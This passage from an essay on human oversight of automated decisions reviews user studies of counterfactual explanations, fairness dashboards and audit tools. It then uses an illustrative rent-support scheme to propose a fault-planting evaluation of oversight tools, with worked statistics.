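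The study recorded participants' judgements but had no right answers to compare them with, so it doesn't show whether lay people can tell a fair model from an unfair one. Their choice of measures is concerning, though. Nobody chose to compare groups' overall approval rates. Participants most often chose a measure the dashboard called counterfactual fairness (31 times out of 128). It was only a what-if test on one feature, which on its own misses discrimination through proxies.

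### Predicting what a system will do

Most experiments on counterfactual explanations test whether people learn how a system behaves. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) gave 127 people a simulated app that used five inputs, such as weight and units drunk, to predict whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants predicted the app's answer for 40 people and got feedback after each one. One group also read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group read causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and a control group read only the result. Everyone then predicted 40 new cases without help.

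| Group | Correct predictions, both parts together |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | 63.6% |
| Causal explanations | 61.4% |
| Result only | 59.0% |

The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group, but only by about two correct answers in 40. Its score did not differ significantly from the causal group's, even though people found counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted the app more after reading them.

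Practice helped people with yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the drinker had a full stomach, but not with numbers such as weight. For the rent office, this suggests that people will learn the effect of a permanent contract more easily than the effect of years at an address. A sweep showing the score for each number of years might help, though the experiment didn't include one.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, ran four more experiments with the alcohol app and renamed its inputs to turn the same cases into an unfamiliar task about chemical safety. In the first experiment, 177 people rated 16 explanations and then predicted 16 new decisions. As before, they rated counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones but predicted no better with them. Familiarity with the task affected accuracy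 more than the type of explanation did. People got 66 percent right for alcohol and 56 percent for chemicals, where guessing would give 50.

In the second experiment, 173 other people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. The counterfactual group did slightly better overall, but counterfactual explanations worked better in cases with a good outcome and causal ones in cases with a bad outcome. A refusal is a bad outcome for the applicant, who may therefore learn more from "refused because of a missed payment" than from "approved if there had been no missed payment". Drink-driving is very different from rent support, so the result may not carry over, but it would be easy to test both letters.

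The last two experiments come closest to oversight, because the app gave the wrong answer every time. People who decided for themselves afterwards agreed with the app's wrong answers in 43 percent of the alcohol cases and 53 percent of the chemical ones. They also rated the false explanations as less helpful when the subject was alcohol. Knowing the subject protected people somewhat, and neither type of explanation protected them more than the other. All four experiments compared two types of explanation, so they can't show whether either is better than no explanation.

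Another line of research uses a game about feeding aliens. Players choose how many leaves of five plants to serve, and the right combination makes the herd grow. After every second round, the game shows what choice would have worked better. Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, recruited 100 players. Half saw the smallest change that would have helped. The others saw only combinations that appeared in the model's training data, and the researchers had expected this feedback to be more useful. They removed careless players and analysed the remaining 74.

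Players who saw the smallest changes had larger herds than the other group in the last two of the 12 rounds. But only the other group did better than chance when asked which plants mattered. An overseer who learns from the smallest changes that flip a decision might likewise get good at reversing refusals without being able to state the rule.

Every group in the study received explanations. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) used the same game and included a group without explanations, but players learned so little in the first experiment that the researchers ran a second one with a simpler setup.

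Newer experiments don't clarify much. Röber and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI system. Each person saw either no explanation, the importance of each feature, a counterfactual with single values, or a counterfactual with ranges. In the rent office, a single-value counterfactual would be that the city approves the case at 8 years, and a range would be that it approves at 8 years or more.

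People's estimates were closer to the true prices when they saw explanations with ranges than when they saw no explanation. Explanations with single values made no significant difference. The paper's claim that ranges are clearly superior is too strong, because the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. No group did better than the rest at predicting the AI system's output for a new house.

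People who had seen ranges also let the system decide more often, as long as they could see all the facts about the house. That helped here because the system usually made smaller errors than they did. An overseer has to notice when the system is wrong, so a display that increases reliance should also be tested on wrong outputs before an office adopts it.

In the loan-decision task of *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who received counterfactual explanations reported a poorer understanding of the AI information on the screen than people who saw that information without an explanation.

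Reading counterfactual explanations seems to improve understanding a little in some tasks and not at all in others. Letting users run their own what-if tests might work better, because they can follow up on a surprising answer, but people in these experiments mostly read explanations that someone else had chosen.

### Why user ratings are a poor guide

In the alcohol experiments, people preferred one kind of explanation but did not predict better with it. In the alien game, one group performed better than the other, but both groups rated the explanations about equally useful. A deployer that asks staff which of two tools they prefer could therefore easily choose the worse one.

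Users' confidence is also weak evidence that they are deciding well. *What-if Analysis for Business Users* (Gathani, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studied 22 managers in marketing, sales, product and operations who had no training in data science. The managers had mostly done what-if analysis in spreadsheets, and they tried a prototype that could test a range of input values and search for inputs that reach a target. After using it for a decision about advertising, they reported deciding faster and with more confidence, but people can do both and still make the wrong decision. The managers also asked for more help in judging how far to trust the predictions.

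A tool could require overseers to write down the outcome they expect before it shows the result of a what-if test, then tell them how often they were right. Someone who expects a permanent contract to flip the refused rent applicant's outcome, and sees a result of 59, which is still a refusal, learns that their prediction was wrong. A helpfulness rating would not show this. Every group in Warren and colleagues' experiment made predictions first, so it doesn't show how much predicting helps. Feedback on known cases reduced misses among people labelling medical images, which is a reason to try giving overseers feedback on their predictions.

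### Testing only what one already suspects

Suppose a caseworker suspects that the city refuses everyone who lacks a permanent contract. The caseworker opens ten refused files, finds no contract in nine of them, and adds one to each of the nine in a what-if test. Several refusals change to approvals. These results fit the suspicion, but they also fit the real formula, in which a contract is only one way to earn points. An approved applicant without a contract would disprove the suspicion. Someone with 8 years at the address and no missed payments, for example, scores 66 and is approved, but a caseworker who opens only refused files will never see that case.

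Psychologists have studied the same mistake with cards. To check that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, a person has to turn over the cards showing odd numbers as well as those showing vowels. Celar and Byrne note that people reason more accurately about how to test a rule when it concerns something familiar, such as stamps on envelopes. Caseworkers may therefore test the rent rules fairly well and do worse with a model whose inputs mean little to them.

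WeAudit's users also focused on familiar categories. Of the 205 tags they added to name an affected group, 37 percent were about race and 32 percent about gender. The tool offered worked examples from earlier expert audits, and users who viewed more of them reported more harms for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77). That may be partly because keen users view more examples and report more harms anyway. The examples also narrowed what users looked for. One student viewed an example about professional and unprofessional hairstyles, then reported on professional and unprofessional headshots.

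The tool showed users which topics others had neglected, to widen the search. Twelve of the 45 users said this nudged them towards those topics, but the tags stayed concentrated on race and gender.

A more direct remedy would be to prompt people to test the opposite of what they suspect. When a caseworker finds that adding a contract changes a refusal to an approval, the tool could show three approved applicants who have no contract, or prompt the caseworker to say which result would count against the suspicion. None of these studies tested such a prompt. It would take a few seconds per test, and the main risk is that people learn to click past it.

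Six WeAudit users said that looking back over a saved history of their prompts helped them notice harms they had missed. Their reports are the only evidence that the history helps, because WeAudit had no comparison group without it. For decisions about people, a compliance officer can also use the history to see how many edits a caseworker tried before one changed the decision.

### Reading a flip as advice

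These experiments suggest that it is tempting to read a changed result in a what-if test as a promise of that outcome, though they didn't measure how often people do so. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated counterfactual explanations on seven qualities and on overall satisfaction. Satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested change was feasible and whether people believed it would bring the outcome they wanted, neither of which a what-if test establishes. A deployer that revises its letters to satisfy applicants may therefore end up with the ones that sound most like promises.

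People often prefer an explanation other than the one with the smallest change. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 online workers preferred the smallest change in only 63.81 percent of cases. The paper then describes a two-day study of 41 people in realistic credit scenarios and a model of how people choose, which predicted their preferred explanation with 84.37 percent accuracy. This is useful for writing letters, but an explanation people prefer can still give bad advice.

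When an overseer enters something impossible, such as more years at an address than the applicant has been alive, a warning is probably better than a block, because overseers need to test changes that no applicant could make, such as a lower age. The alien game also gives some reason for caution about blocking, since explanations limited to combinations from the data were less useful. But the game used invented plants, so players couldn't tell what was realistic, and nobody has shown the same result for rent files. A tool for applicants could reasonably be stricter.

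The wording of a what-if result might help people more than blocking edits would. Besides stating that all other inputs stayed fixed, the tool could list the inputs that often change with the edited one. To test this, researchers could show people the result and ask whether the real applicant would get support after finding a permanent job. The correct answer is that they can't tell from the what-if result.

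### Treating a small difference as proof

Participants in the credit dashboard study also said how much unfairness they would accept. On average, they allowed a deviation of 3.2 percent on one measure comparing foreign workers with other people, and 3.5 percent on another comparing people by number of dependants. AI experts are often less strict, allowing 10 or 20 percent.

With 200 test cases, chance alone would often produce gaps that large. Suppose there are 100 people in each of two groups, and everyone has the same 70 percent chance of approval. The typical random variation in the gap is:

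> standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100) ≈ 6.5 points

The gap would exceed 3.5 points in almost six in ten samples, even though the system treats the groups alike. Some of the participants' measures include only people who turned out to have good credit, so they use fewer cases and vary even more.

The participants were asked how much unfairness they would tolerate, and "hardly any" is a reasonable answer. A tool should treat this limit separately from the number of cases needed to establish that a system exceeds it. For example, the tool could let the user set a limit of 3 points and then report, "The gap is 5 points, but with this many cases it could be anywhere from −8 to 18."

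Such a display should discourage hasty accusations. It could also give a deployer an excuse to dismiss every gap in a small office, so it should include the smallest detectable gap, as Ferrara proposes. None of these experiments tested whether lay overseers read intervals correctly, but the business managers asked for help with uncertain predictions, which suggests that many overseers would need some guidance.

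### An evaluation with planted faults

Researchers have compared several forms of explanation with each other, but these studies contain no controlled test of comparison pages, prompts, intervals, input warnings or test histories in an oversight tool. A supplier or a large deployer could run one by planting faults in a copy of a system. For the rent office, evaluators would make up applications and prepare ten versions of the log and formula, five with a fault and five without. Half of the versions might look like this:

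| What the evaluators prepare | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Late payments recorded as missed in 60 files | A data-entry fault, with examples from the ledger |
| Software that drops the permanent contract from online applications | The contract has no effect online |
| A formula that deducts 4 points from group Q | The formula uses group membership |
| A sound formula and a log of 100 applications with a 15-point gap caused by chance | Too few cases to establish unfair treatment |
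| A sound formula and several refusals that flip when someone adds a contract | The system follows its rule |

The evaluators would randomly assign caseworkers to use either the new tool or their current ones, perhaps plain records and a spreadsheet. Each caseworker would check all ten versions in random order, without knowing how many contain a fault. For each version, they would report either a fault or no fault and give their evidence. Someone who doesn't know which tool each caseworker used would mark the reports, counting a hit only if the report identified the planted fault.

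Suppose each group has 20 people, so it makes 100 attempts at faulty versions and 100 at sound ones. Attempts take 10 minutes on average.

| Result | Spreadsheet | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found, out of 100 | 40 | 60 |
| False alarms, out of 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Working time per fault found | 50 minutes | 33 minutes |

The tool's users took less time per finding and found half again as many faults as the spreadsheet users, but they found more only because they reported more readily. They were no better at telling faulty versions from sound ones. With the same sensitivity, the spreadsheet users would have had about 63 hits if they had accepted a false-alarm rate of 40 percent. The office could have achieved this improvement without the tool by asking its staff to report more of their doubts.

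False alarms also take time to clear. If each one takes a colleague 30 minutes, the total rises to 65 minutes per fault found with the spreadsheet and 53 with the tool. False alarms make up a larger share of reports when faults are rare. If only 5 of 100 versions had a fault, the tool's users would make 3 correct reports and 38 false ones at these rates. People also tend to miss a larger share of faults when there are few to find, so part of the test should contain few faults.

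With twenty people per group, a study would have roughly an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rise from 40 to 60 percent from random variation, if the 100 attempts in each group were independent. They aren't, because careful people will find more faults than careless ones. Forty people per group would be safer. That is more than most of the audit studies had in total, but each person would be needed for less than two hours.

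The participants should be people who do the job. Celar and Byrne's results suggest that caseworkers would do better than students on rent files but might do no better on an unfamiliar credit model. Repeating the test after a few months of use would also be worthwhile, because by then people will have learned the tool's shortcuts and may have stopped reading its warnings.

Evaluators can plant only the faults they have thought of, and IndieLabel's most interesting findings were ones the experts had missed. Evaluators should therefore keep every report that doesn't match a planted fault and have someone check it against the files before counting it as a false alarm, because a few may be real.
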